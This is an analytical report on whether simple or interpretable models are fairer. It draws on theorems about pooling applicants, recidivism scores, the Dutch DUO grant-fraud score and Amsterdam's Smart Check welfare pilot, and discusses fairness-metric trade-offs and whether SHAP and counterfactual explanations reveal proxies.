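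The improved rule in the example also uses group membership, putting ten people from D ahead of 40 people from A who have the same results. No rule that ignored group could strictly improve on the exam-only rule. With 100 places, the exam-only rule already admits the 100 people with the highest merit, so any rule that is at least as good must admit the same 100. With fewer places, a group-blind rule could raise average merit only by admitting more of the people who passed the essay. This would lower D's share, because D makes up 20% of those who passed and 40% of those who failed.

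Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend the use of group membership. The groups might be defined by region or schooling, which colleges often consider openly. Even where the law forbids using group membership, lawmakers need to know what is lost under the ban. They also point out that group membership would not make the college's choices more efficient if the college used the full information, so the improved rules use it mainly to correct for harm done by simplifying. But a lender that may not use race cannot make this correction directly. The ban also stops the lender from openly acting on the incentive in the second theorem, though a good proxy for race could serve the same purpose.

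The disadvantage condition is also strong, because D's relative share must fall at every step up in merit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a lower average in D is not enough. In their counterexample, average merit is 0.182 in group A and 0.174 in group D. But D has the higher average both among people who have the more important of two features (0.825 to 0.72) and among people who lack it (0.050 to 0.047), a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. A college that knew only this feature would have a reason to favour D, so the second theorem fails.

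The first theorem is more robust. Agarwal proves a version without the disadvantage condition that still guarantees a strict gain in D's share for rules that ignore group. He also objects to judging fairness by that share alone, since a perfectly accurate rule can then look unfair. His own measure adds up mistakes, giving those that hurt D (rejecting its good applicants or accepting bad ones from A) at least as much weight as those that hurt A. If a good applicant is one who passed both tests, picking the 50 best would be perfectly fair by this measure, although 80% of them come from A. Simple rules can be improved by either standard, but what the college should do instead depends on which one it uses.

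Neither paper covers linear models. A linear model can give a different score to every kind of applicant, so it need not pool anyone. This is a large gap, because lenders have long relied on logistic regression, a linear model that converts its total into a probability. According to *findr* (2026), a paper on interpretable credit models, lenders chose it partly because it is easy to audit and explain. A points score with only a few possible totals is also linear, but it does pool applicants. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove a more general version of their theorems that applies to any pooling that ignores group membership. It would cover such a score if people with higher totals have higher average merit.

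Finally, the theorems assume that merit does not depend on group once all the features are known. But managers' ratings and police arrest records might depend on group even among people who are otherwise alike. A more detailed model trained on such records could reproduce their discrimination more precisely.

### Rudin's case for simple models

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data organised into meaningful features. When she worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and fixing these improved performance much more.

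If she is right about a particular problem, the theorems matter less there, because pooling people does harm only when the people in a cell differ in ways that the data could reveal. The college in the example threw away an informative essay, but when predicting who will be arrested again, nothing in the data may add much to age and criminal record.

Rudin's three-rule alternative to COMPAS addresses that problem. Software derived the list from records in Broward County, Florida, and it predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of these conditions:

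- aged 18 to 20 and male
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- more than three prior offences

For everyone else it predicts no arrest.

The list supports her claim that bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable model. Anyone can see that, among 19-year-olds with no record, it flags men but not women. Sex and age are protected attributes in many settings, and the list uses both openly, though she describes sex as optional in this model. A court could discuss whether that is acceptable without hiring a statistician, but making the list readable does not remove sex from its rules.

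Simplicity also does not remove differences in error rates. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias because its false positive and false negative rates differed between Black and white defendants. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) cites later research that found a similar disparity even in a model that used only age. The researchers attributed the disparity to how the data arose rather than to COMPAS itself.

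Simple models seem fairer in one respect, because they need fewer inputs and so leave less room for data-entry errors. People fill in the COMPAS survey by hand, and Rudin points out that if they make a mistake in 1% of the entries, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one. (The figure is 73% for 130 entries if the errors are independent.) Two people with identical histories could receive different bail decisions because of a typing error. With three entries, only about 3% of forms would contain a mistake, and a defendant could check every entry.

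### What a size limit does to small groups

The software behind the rule list looks for the model that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the software adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point across the whole population.

A penalty on each added rule can work against small groups. Suppose the software adds a rule only if it corrects the predictions for at least 1% of the population. If a group makes up 3% of the population, a rule that affects only that group has to correct the predictions for at least a third of its members. For a group that makes up 60%, the rule has to correct only one prediction in 60. The small group is therefore more likely to have its cases decided by rules that fit other people.

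*Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from France's financial supervisor, describes a related effect in training. Models tend to learn patterns typical of the majority first and those specific to minorities later, so a model with limited capacity, or one whose training ends early, may amplify bias. The paper also warns of a risk with more complex models, because non-linear models can combine a modest difference with other variables and turn it into a disproportionate one.

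Wang and colleagues' data from Kentucky allow a rough check. They built several interpretable models of reoffending and found that the best of them predicted as well as black-box models on all 12 versions of the problem they tried. One was a points score that a judge could work out mentally. It gives a point each for having at least two, three and five prior arrests. The total corresponds to a risk of 12%, 27%, 50% or 73% of a new conviction within two years. Another, called an explainable boosting machine, uses more features and lets people inspect the effect of each. The team measured how well each model ranked people within each racial group, using AUROC:

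| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.696 |
| Points score | 0.705 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

The points score performs almost equally well for Black and white defendants by this measure, with a smaller gap than the richer model. But it ranks all groups less accurately, and the loss is about twice as large for the "other" group (0.076) as for Black (0.037) or white (0.043) defendants. This pattern is consistent with simplification hurting small groups most. However, the "other" group made up only 2.5% of the sample, so chance may explain some of the difference.

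Wang and colleagues concluded that both models were approximately fair to Black and white defendants. They relied on the comparison of AUROC and on calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at about the same rate whatever their race. They did not use the kind of measure behind ProPublica's complaint, which compares the scores given to people in each group who do not reoffend. They argued that a model that uses prior offences will fail that test whenever one group has more of them on average, so applying it requires first deciding whether the records are biased. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the records are biased. Every line of the Kentucky score is about arrests. Reading it shows exactly how much the score depends on them, but not whether the police arrest Black and white people equally readily for the same conduct.

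Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The Kentucky figures suggest that anyone applying this rule should compare the two models' performance for each group as well as overall.

### Choosing a fair model among the simple ones

Two equally simple models can differ in fairness. Suppose the college in the example keeps the essay and drops the exam. The 100 people who passed the essay have an average merit of 7.5, and 40% of them come from D. The essay-only and exam-only rules each use one feature, but under the essay-only rule average merit is half a point lower and D's share is ten percentage points higher.

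In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022) developed software that searches for the most accurate decision tree of a given depth while limiting the gap between groups in approval rates, false positive rates or one of several other measures. The software needs data on people's groups to build the tree, but the finished tree does not have to use that data. This matters where the law forbids a lender to use race in its decisions.

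At the same level of disparity, the best complex models were about 4.2 percentage points more accurate than these trees. Jo and colleagues call this difference the "price of interpretability." It is larger than Rudin's argument would suggest, though they compared models under a fairness limit and she did not. However, the trees consistently came close to full parity, which the other methods rarely did.

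Wang and colleagues worry that many techniques for making a model fairer also make it unreadable, because they transform the features or adjust the predictions afterwards. Building the fairness limit into the search avoids this problem. This is consistent with the first theorem, under which a more complex rule could do better still.

### Simple and complex models on real data

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) found that logistic regression had a smaller disparity than more complex models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. None of the models received sensitive attributes as inputs. The study used the disparate-impact ratio, which is the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of everyone else.

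| | Disparate-impact ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.67 | 0.734 |
| Neural network | 0.58 | 0.792 |

If the lender approved 60% of other applicants, these ratios would mean it approved about 40% of the disadvantaged group with logistic regression and 35% with the neural network. American employment guidelines, which Chhun and colleagues say have influenced finance, generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Both ratios are well below that threshold, though the more readable model, logistic regression, was less unequal.

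The comparison covers one lender and one disadvantaged group. The ratios also cannot show whether the neural network exaggerated a difference in risk or measured it more accurately. Chhun and colleagues describe how to test this by comparing the gap in a model's outputs with the gap in actual outcomes, such as defaults. The model has amplified the disparity if the gap in its outputs is larger, and has passed on an existing disparity if the two gaps are about the same.

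Research on American mortgages found a similar pattern. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that Fuster and colleagues (2022) found machine-learning credit scores more accurate on average than traditional ones, but with larger racial disparities. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) adds that they modelled the whole mortgage market, including how lenders set prices, and found that the better predictions expanded credit overall but widened the gap in interest rates between racial groups. A borrower might therefore be more likely to get a loan under the complex model but still pay more for it than a borrower of another race. The complex model may seem fairer or less fair depending on whether one looks at access or price.

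These studies compare different types of model, which vary in more than complexity. A cleaner test is to make one type of model gradually more complex. Two papers have done this, and they reached opposite conclusions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) used income data from one district of California. Decision trees with only one or two levels were the least unfair, and unequal treatment grew with complexity before levelling off. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) used data on law students, incomes and crime. More complex models were generally fairer, except in a couple of cases where complexity made no significant difference.

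The most likely explanation is that the two papers measured different things. The first paper used a second model to try to predict each person's group from how much each feature contributed to that person's prediction. A tree with only one question provides very little information for this, so it will tend to look fair. The second paper compared how accurate the predictions were for each group. A complex model can treat two groups more differently and still be more equally accurate for them, because it can learn the patterns of both. In the college example, restoring the essay would remove the errors about D's strongest applicants and also reduce D's share of the places.

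In *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) compared models on parole data from the state of Georgia. They found no consistent winner either, as no single model was the most accurate, the fairest and the most interpretable.

In Alcarva's study, correcting for bias mattered more than the choice between a simple and a complex model. Reweighing, which changes how much each past case counts in training, raised the disparate-impact ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUROC by only 0.011. Adversarial debiasing typically trains the model against a second one, which is trained to predict each applicant's group from the first model's predictions. It produced a ratio of 0.84 and an AUROC of 0.765, both better than the uncorrected logistic regression's. The difference between the two uncorrected models was only 0.09.

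## What happened when public bodies used simple or explainable models?

Two Dutch public bodies have tried readable models on real people. From 2012 to 2023, the national student-finance agency, DUO, used a points score based on three factors to decide which students to check for misuse of a grant. In 2023, the city of Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a more complex but still readable model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Neither model used nationality or origin as an input, yet both produced different results for people of different origins. Showing this required data that the models did not contain.

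### DUO's three factors

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, worth about €200 a month extra for vocational students in 2024. DUO suspected that some of them did not live at the address they had registered. It therefore gave every recipient a risk score from 0 to 180, which officials used when choosing whom to visit at home. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, set out the formula:

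score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Students got more points if they were younger or lived closer to their parents. The adjustment added up to 30 points in some cases, depending on when the student had left home.

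A 19-year-old who lives six kilometres from her parents and has no adjustment gets 65 points for distance and age. At the lowest vocational levels her score becomes 78, which DUO classed as high risk (60 or more). At university it becomes 52, which counted as medium. Anyone who reads the formula can see that the vocational student scores 50% higher, but the formula contains no information about who attends which kind of school.

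The three criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and court judgments. DUO later hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch NGO that tests algorithms for bias, to examine the process. Its report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), reports no sign that parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO of possible bias. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* says instead that DUO employees and lawyers did raise concerns and that DUO failed to investigate them properly. In 2019, after a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO checked whether the score discriminated directly and concluded that it did not. This was correct because origin was not in the formula, but DUO does not seem to have looked for indirect discrimination.

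### What the data on origin added

In June 2023, journalists reported that lawyers had represented 376 students in disputes with DUO over the grant, and that 367 of those students had a migration background. The education minister stopped DUO from using the score and ordered random checks instead.

The ministry commissioned a study from the consultancy PwC. The government told the lower house of parliament that PwC had found that DUO had never substantiated parts of the model and had maintained it badly, and that the selection process as a whole had discriminated indirectly. But PwC had no data on the students' own backgrounds, so it used migration statistics by postcode.

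Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, filled this gap in May 2024 with group totals based on the countries where students and their parents were born. Algorithm Audit used these totals in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) to follow the 248,650 students who received the grant in February 2014. Of these students, 22% had what the Dutch reports call a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent came from outside Europe. The ratios below are Algorithm Audit's, and the approximate percentages are calculated from its counts.

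| Share of each group in 2014 | Non-European background | Dutch origin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk by the score | 28% | 14% | 2.0 |
| Chosen by officials for a visit | 3.2% | 0.5% | 6.2 |
| Visited, but no misuse found | 1.3% | 0.4% | 3.0 |

Two of the three factors, education level and distance from parents, produced the disparity in the scores. Students with a non-European background made up 63% of those at the lowest vocational levels and 13% of those at university. They also made up more than 40% of the students who lived within a kilometre of their parents, but 11% of those who lived more than 50 kilometres away. The third factor, age, lowered their scores because they were older on average and older students got fewer points, but not by enough to cancel out the other two.

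A plain comparison of the groups would have missed the problem in 2019, when students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk (0.9 times as likely). This was because the formula gave students a score of zero if DUO did not know where their parents lived, which was common for refugees and other students born abroad. Of the 11,260 students with an unknown distance, 71% had a non-European background. Among students whose distance was known, Algorithm Audit's counts imply that 48% of those with a non-European background were rated high risk, compared with 34% of everyone else. An auditor who had not read the formula would have had little reason to separate students with known and unknown distances.

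### What officials added after the score

The score only ranked students. Officials then went through the list and chose 2,810 people to visit in 2014. Among students the score had rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be chosen as those of Dutch origin. Inspecting the formula could not have revealed this disparity, because it arose when officials chose whom to visit.

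The officials' instructions may explain part of the disparity. They favoured visits to students who were registered with relatives or close to their parents, and ruled out visits to student housing. Distance from parents therefore affected both a student's score and the officials' choice of whom to visit. Students with the same postcode as their parents had scores 3.7 times the average, but their chance of a visit was 8.3 times the average. Algorithm Audit found no indication that individual officials were prejudiced, though it did not investigate how the disparity at this stage arose.

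Although the score did not use surnames, other evidence suggests that they influenced which students DUO employees picked, a worse problem than badly designed instructions. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that people knew as early as 2010 that employees were mainly picking vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* reports that the ministry admitted students with such surnames were more likely to receive visits.

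DUO concluded from the visits that 1,240 of the 2,810 students had misused the grant, and 86% of these had a non-European background. Algorithm Audit attributes this largely to how heavily DUO checked that group. Heavy checking explains the large number of cases, but it doesn't by itself explain why a visit to one of these students was more likely to find misuse. The counts imply that about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background did, compared with less than 20% for students of Dutch origin. The process would have seemed more unfair to students of Dutch origin if judged only by its false discovery rate, the share of visits that found no misuse.

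This gap may have arisen because misuse was more common among the students officials chose from one group, or because inspectors judged that group more harshly. DUO had to show only that a student plausibly did not live at the registered address, and did not have to prove that they lived with their parents. Algorithm Audit concluded that the data could not show whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often.

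### Did the factors predict misuse?

Visits after selection found misuse about ten times as often as random visits, which found it in 3.6% of cases in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017. The process was effective in that sense, but not every factor was necessarily useful. When Algorithm Audit tested the factors on the two random samples, it found support for some of the distance categories and none for age. Education was significantly linked to misuse in 2014 but not in 2017.

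These tests could easily have missed a real link, because the samples of 387 and 293 students contained only about 14 and 11 cases of misuse. Still, DUO had used the factors for a decade without showing that they were linked to misuse. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had based them on "experience and common sense". Computable reports that the authority concluded that the criteria had no objective justification and that the algorithm was discriminatory and therefore unlawful.

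Amnesty International also accused DUO of discriminating by social and economic position, because the formula gave vocational students higher scores. Anyone reading the formula could see this difference in treatment without outside data. In another answer to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the government accepted that education type was not a justified criterion because its link with misuse was too weak, but pointed out that the Dutch equal treatment act does not cover this criterion.

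The minister apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. In November the government announced that it would reverse all decisions based on the selection system between 2012 and June 2023 and compensate the students. Holstege and colleagues put the cost of the plan at €61 million.

They also tested whether software could have found the problem without data on students' origin. Their program divides students into clusters and looks for those with unusually many high-risk ratings. In the 2014 data, 50% of students in the worst-affected cluster were rated high-risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. Students in that cluster were mostly vocational students who lived near their parents, and an estimated 41% had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the other clusters. This result could have prompted someone at DUO to ask who these students were. But the program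 sorted students by the same three factors that the formula used, so much of what it found was already visible in the formula. Showing the link to origin still required data from Statistics Netherlands.

### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam's officials knew about earlier scandals and wanted to avoid another. When someone applies for welfare in the city, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can request bank records and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped a model would send fewer people to investigators and choose them better.

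It used an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up one curve per feature:

total = starting value + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Each x is a fact about the applicant, and each f is a curve that converts it into points. Unlike the straight lines in a linear model, these curves can bend, so points might rise with assets up to some amount and then fall. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), turns the total into a risk score between 0 and 1.

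Training starts with a flat curve for each feature. The software fits a very small decision tree to the model's current errors, using only the first feature, and adds a fraction of the result to that feature's curve. It then does the same for the next feature, and cycles through all the features many times. Because each tree uses only one feature, each feature's trees can be added together and drawn as one graph. Some versions also include a few terms that combine two features, each of which can be drawn as a coloured grid.

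Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting value is −0.4 and that an applicant gets 0.5 for having received benefits before, 0.3 for assets, −0.1 for the number of addresses on file and nothing for the rest. The total is 0.3, which gives a risk score of 0.57. Smart Check flagged scores above 0.56, so this applicant would face investigation, and anyone could see that the score would have been below the threshold without the points for assets.

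The 15 features included earlier benefits, total assets and number of addresses. None was a protected attribute, and the city avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates reviewed the plans, and its objections led the city to use fewer features and remove age. The list of features therefore let people without technical training improve the model, although the council eventually opposed the whole project.

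A proxy spread over many curves would be harder to spot, since each curve might look reasonable on its own. Yeom and colleagues' search for combined proxies in linear models could in principle help, because this model is also a sum of terms. The city used a simpler check, comparing outcomes across groups.

### The first results

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and then ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. Investigators decided which applications really warranted investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first model:

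| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The false positive share is the proportion of all the people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. The city chose to equalise this measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

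The false discovery rate points the other way. A flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which public bodies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had a different bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

The disagreement between the last two rows of the table is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that truly warrants investigation. The false negative rate is the share of those people whom the model fails to flag. Counting the people in each category gives

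false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

where FDR is the false discovery rate and FNR the false negative rate. If two groups have the same FDR and the same FNR, the last two factors are identical for both. The false positive rates can then be equal only if p is equal too.

It follows that if p differs between two groups, and the model flags some people in each group correctly and some wrongly, the groups cannot have equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal false discovery rates all at once.

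In Amsterdam's data, investigators judged that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants warranted investigation (both figures follow from the table above). Suppose the city had kept the results for Dutch applicants and adjusted those for non-Dutch applicants to match. It could have matched both error rates, or it could have matched the false discovery rate and the false negative rate:

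| | Dutch | Non-Dutch, first model | Non-Dutch, error rates matched | Non-Dutch, FDR and FNR matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% | 26% | 43% |
| False negative rate | 56% | 41% | 56% | 56% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 33% | 28% | 40% |

Matching the error rates would have nearly doubled the gap in false discovery rates, while matching the false discovery and false negative rates would have left the gap in false positive rates almost as wide.

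The city's own measure also conflicts with these. If the city had reduced the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants, a non-Dutch applicant who did not warrant investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. This is because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation, so the same number of mistakes per hundred applicants would have fallen on fewer people.

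Under the theorem, two of the three measures can still be equal, and better data or a better model can narrow several gaps at once. The theorem doesn't determine which measure to give up. The Rathenau Instituut's *Non-discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022), a research institute's advice to the Dutch parliament, describes that choice as inherently political, since it depends on what people mean by fairness.

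The theorem also takes p as given, but in Amsterdam p came from investigators' judgments, and the city admitted its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the true difference between the groups was smaller than 13 points, and some flags counted as correct were mistakes.

### The correction and the live pilot

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. Among people who had warranted investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among people who had not, it did the reverse. Retraining the model on the reweighted data weakened the association between non-Western nationality and suspicion.

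On the earlier applications, the correction made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, so it worked by the city's chosen measure. However, the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The disadvantage also grew for parents, who had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged. The city had not tested for bias against parents, and Lighthouse Reports discovered it later.

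The model's structure makes side effects like this harm to parents likely, even though the harm does not follow from the theorem. Smart Check did not use nationality as an input, so reweighting could help non-Western applicants only by changing the curves for features such as assets or earlier benefits. Any change to a curve affects everyone with the same value of that feature. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a related problem, that a model could be fair to migrants on average but still unfair to migrant women.

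In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and was barely better at finding applications that warranted investigation. In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000.

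### Where the reversal could have come from

Everyone involved could read Smart Check's curves, but Lighthouse Reports still found it hard to explain why the system's performance had declined. There are several possible causes, and only some of them are in the model.

The clearest problem was the threshold of 0.56, which was probably too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data warranted investigation, because they came from people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious, while the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of people. This mismatch would explain the excess of flags. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold, without changing any of the model's curves, but this would not necessarily have closed the gaps between groups.

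A change in who applied could have affected those gaps. For instance, if more of the women who applied in 2023 had received benefits before, a curve that adds points for earlier benefits would have raised women's scores relative to men's. The curve would have looked the same as a year earlier, so inspecting it would not have revealed the change.

The labels could have contributed in two ways. A model trained on caseworkers' suspicions will tend to learn their prejudices. Investigators' judgments also determine which flags count as mistakes, so if investigators became more or less strict with some groups, the model's bias would appear to change.

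Of the possible explanations, reweighting is the one most clearly found in the model itself. It may have overcorrected, because the city had tuned it to the nationalities and features of past applicants. This could help explain why Dutch applicants fared worse. It less obviously explains the reversal between men and women, because the city had not tried to correct for sex.

Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 22% of them and 18% of the men, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in 20. If the rates were 11% and 9%, chance would produce a gap at least as large as theirs in nearly one pilot in five. The other reversals make chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, but the pilot was too small to measure each gap precisely.

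The figures are somewhat uncertain. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, although the differences did not change the main findings.

After the pilot, the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Smart Check's page in the government's Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness* and last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. The page still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That was the finding before the pilot, and someone relying on the register would not learn that the live results contradicted it.

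DUO's ministry has announced plans to develop a new risk-based system. *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by a Dutch state commission (Staatscommissie), examines the broader question of whether data-driven profiling is compatible at all with a government's duty to prevent discrimination.

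## Do explanations of a complex model's predictions show which proxies it uses?

Nobody can read a forest of a thousand decision trees, or a neural network with millions of weights, the way Amsterdam's officials could read Smart Check's curves. Developers of such models often provide post hoc explanations, and two kinds are common in work on bias. A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction, and a counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the prediction. Both come from a method separate from the model, unlike the reasons a language model can write for its own answers.

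### Sharing out the credit

A popular attribution method, SHAP, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the features are the players. To find a feature's contribution, the method compares the model's average output with and without knowledge of that feature. The answer depends on which other features are already known, so the method averages over all the possibilities:

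credit for feature i = sum over all T of [v(T and i) − v(T)] / [n × C(n − 1, |T|)]

Here n is the number of features, T is any set of features that leaves out i, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of such sets the same size as T. The term v(T) is the model's average output when the features in T keep the applicant's values and the rest come from randomly chosen people.

Suppose a bank approves everyone from the north of a city, and approves southerners only if they have a high salary. Half the applicants live in each region, and 20% of the applicants in each region have a high salary. The bank refuses a low-paid southerner. To explain why, the method needs four averages:

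| What the method holds fixed | Share approved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Region (south) | 20% |
| Salary (low) | 50% |
| Both | 0% |

If the method starts with region, region lowers the approval rate by 40 points and salary lowers it by another 20. If it starts with salary, salary lowers the rate by 10 points and region by another 50. Averaging the two orders gives region a score of −45 and salary a score of −15. Shapley scores always add up to the difference between the applicant's rate and the overall rate, which here is 0% minus 60%, or −60 points. With 30 features, there are more than 500 million sets to consider for each feature, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample.

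### The smallest change that would reverse a decision

The same applicant could instead learn that the bank would have approved her if she had lived in the north. It would also have approved her if she had earned a high salary. Which change is smaller depends on how the developer weighs moving house against getting a raise.

If a model takes race as an input, a counterfactual explanation can mention race directly. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a logistic regression on COMPAS data from Florida with race included. One of their explanations was that the model would have classed a defendant called Nolan as unlikely to reoffend if he had been white.

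But changing race reversed the prediction for only 23 of roughly 1,000 people in the test data. All 23 were borderline cases, in which the model was at most 54% confident. Race affected everyone's score, but for most people the effect was too small to reverse the prediction by itself. For those people, an explanation that changes one feature at a time would not include race.

### Comparing explanations between groups

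An auditor looking for bias has to compare many people's explanations. Shapley scores make this convenient because the differences between two groups' average scores for each feature add up to the gap in their approval rates. Suppose that 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north, and that salaries are distributed the same way everywhere. The bank then approves 84% of group A and 36% of group B. Region has an average score of +24 in group A and −24 in group B, while salary averages zero in both, so region accounts for the whole 48-point gap.

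An auditor can use counterfactual explanations to find which features most often block each group. The auditor needs to count all applicants, because everyone the bank refuses is a low-paid southerner, so the refused members of both groups would get the same explanations. Among all applicants, living in the south blocks 64% of group B and 16% of group A. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) describes a related comparison of how far refused people in each group are from approval. This distance can differ between groups even when the usual fairness measures show no gap.

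Averages can also hide a proxy. The masked bank described earlier approves interested applicants from white zip codes and uninterested applicants from Black ones. Zip code gets a score of +25 or −25 for every applicant, but the two values cancel out in each group's average. If the auditor ignored the signs, the scores would show that zip code matters, but not that it stands in for race. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* calls the general problem procedural bias, where a model's outputs meet every standard fairness criterion but the process that produces them is unfair.

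### Why a low score proves little

A model may use proxies for race even when an explanation gives race a score close to zero. If the model was trained without race, then race has no score at all, however well the other inputs predict it. Deck and colleagues found that some researchers had nonetheless treated a low score as a guarantee that a model favours each group equally often.

A model can also spread one effect across several correlated features, which lowers each feature's score. In the loan example from the start of this report, region stood in for race and moved the interest rate by 0.6 points. If the bank's data had ten columns that all recorded region in different ways, a model could give each a weight of 0.06. Every customer would pay the same rate as before, but each column's score would be a tenth as large and might not stand out. The score for race would shrink in the same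 way if the data contained close copies of the race column.

The scores also depend on how the method fills in the features it treats as unknown. Take the simplest bank, which approves every northerner and refuses every southerner, and suppose that it now records each applicant's group but its model ignores it. To score a southerner from group B, the method has to work out an average approval rate when it knows only her group. It could draw the missing region from all applicants, or only from members of group B:

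| Where the missing region comes from | Score for region | Score for group |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −50 | 0 |
| Applicants in the same group | −35 | −15 |

The zero correctly reflects that the model does not use group. The −15 reflects an association between group and the outcome. An auditor who doesn't know which version the software uses could confuse the two. Drawing from all applicants has a disadvantage too, because it can create impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history, for whom the model's output may mean little. According to Deck and colleagues, SHAP and LIME, another popular attribution method, do not account for correlations between features.

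A high score for a protected attribute does not prove that a model is unfair. Deck and colleagues give the example of college entrance tests, which richer applicants can afford to prepare for and retake. The same result may therefore predict different things in different groups, and a model that takes group into account could be fairer to the poorer group.

### Where the influence goes when race is deleted

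Attributions are more informative when an auditor can compare models trained with and without the protected attribute. In Grabowicz and colleagues' loan example, deleting race raises region's score from zero to 0.6 points. This increase reveals that region is a proxy for race, but an auditor who saw only the model trained without race would see only that it uses salary and region. Grabowicz and colleagues found the same shift in simulated data, where a model trained without the protected attribute relied more on a feature the more closely that feature correlated with the attribute.

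To prevent this, they keep the attribute during training and average it out afterwards:

prediction(x) = sum over z of P(z) × f(x, z)

Here f is the model trained with race, x is everything else about the applicant, and P(z) is the share of the population in racial group z. The software runs each applicant through the model once as a member of every group and averages the results, weighted by P(z), so the lender does not need to know the applicant's race. In the loan example, race then adds the same constant to everyone's rate, and region keeps its weight of zero. This averaging removes the gap between the groups, which deleting race only narrowed.

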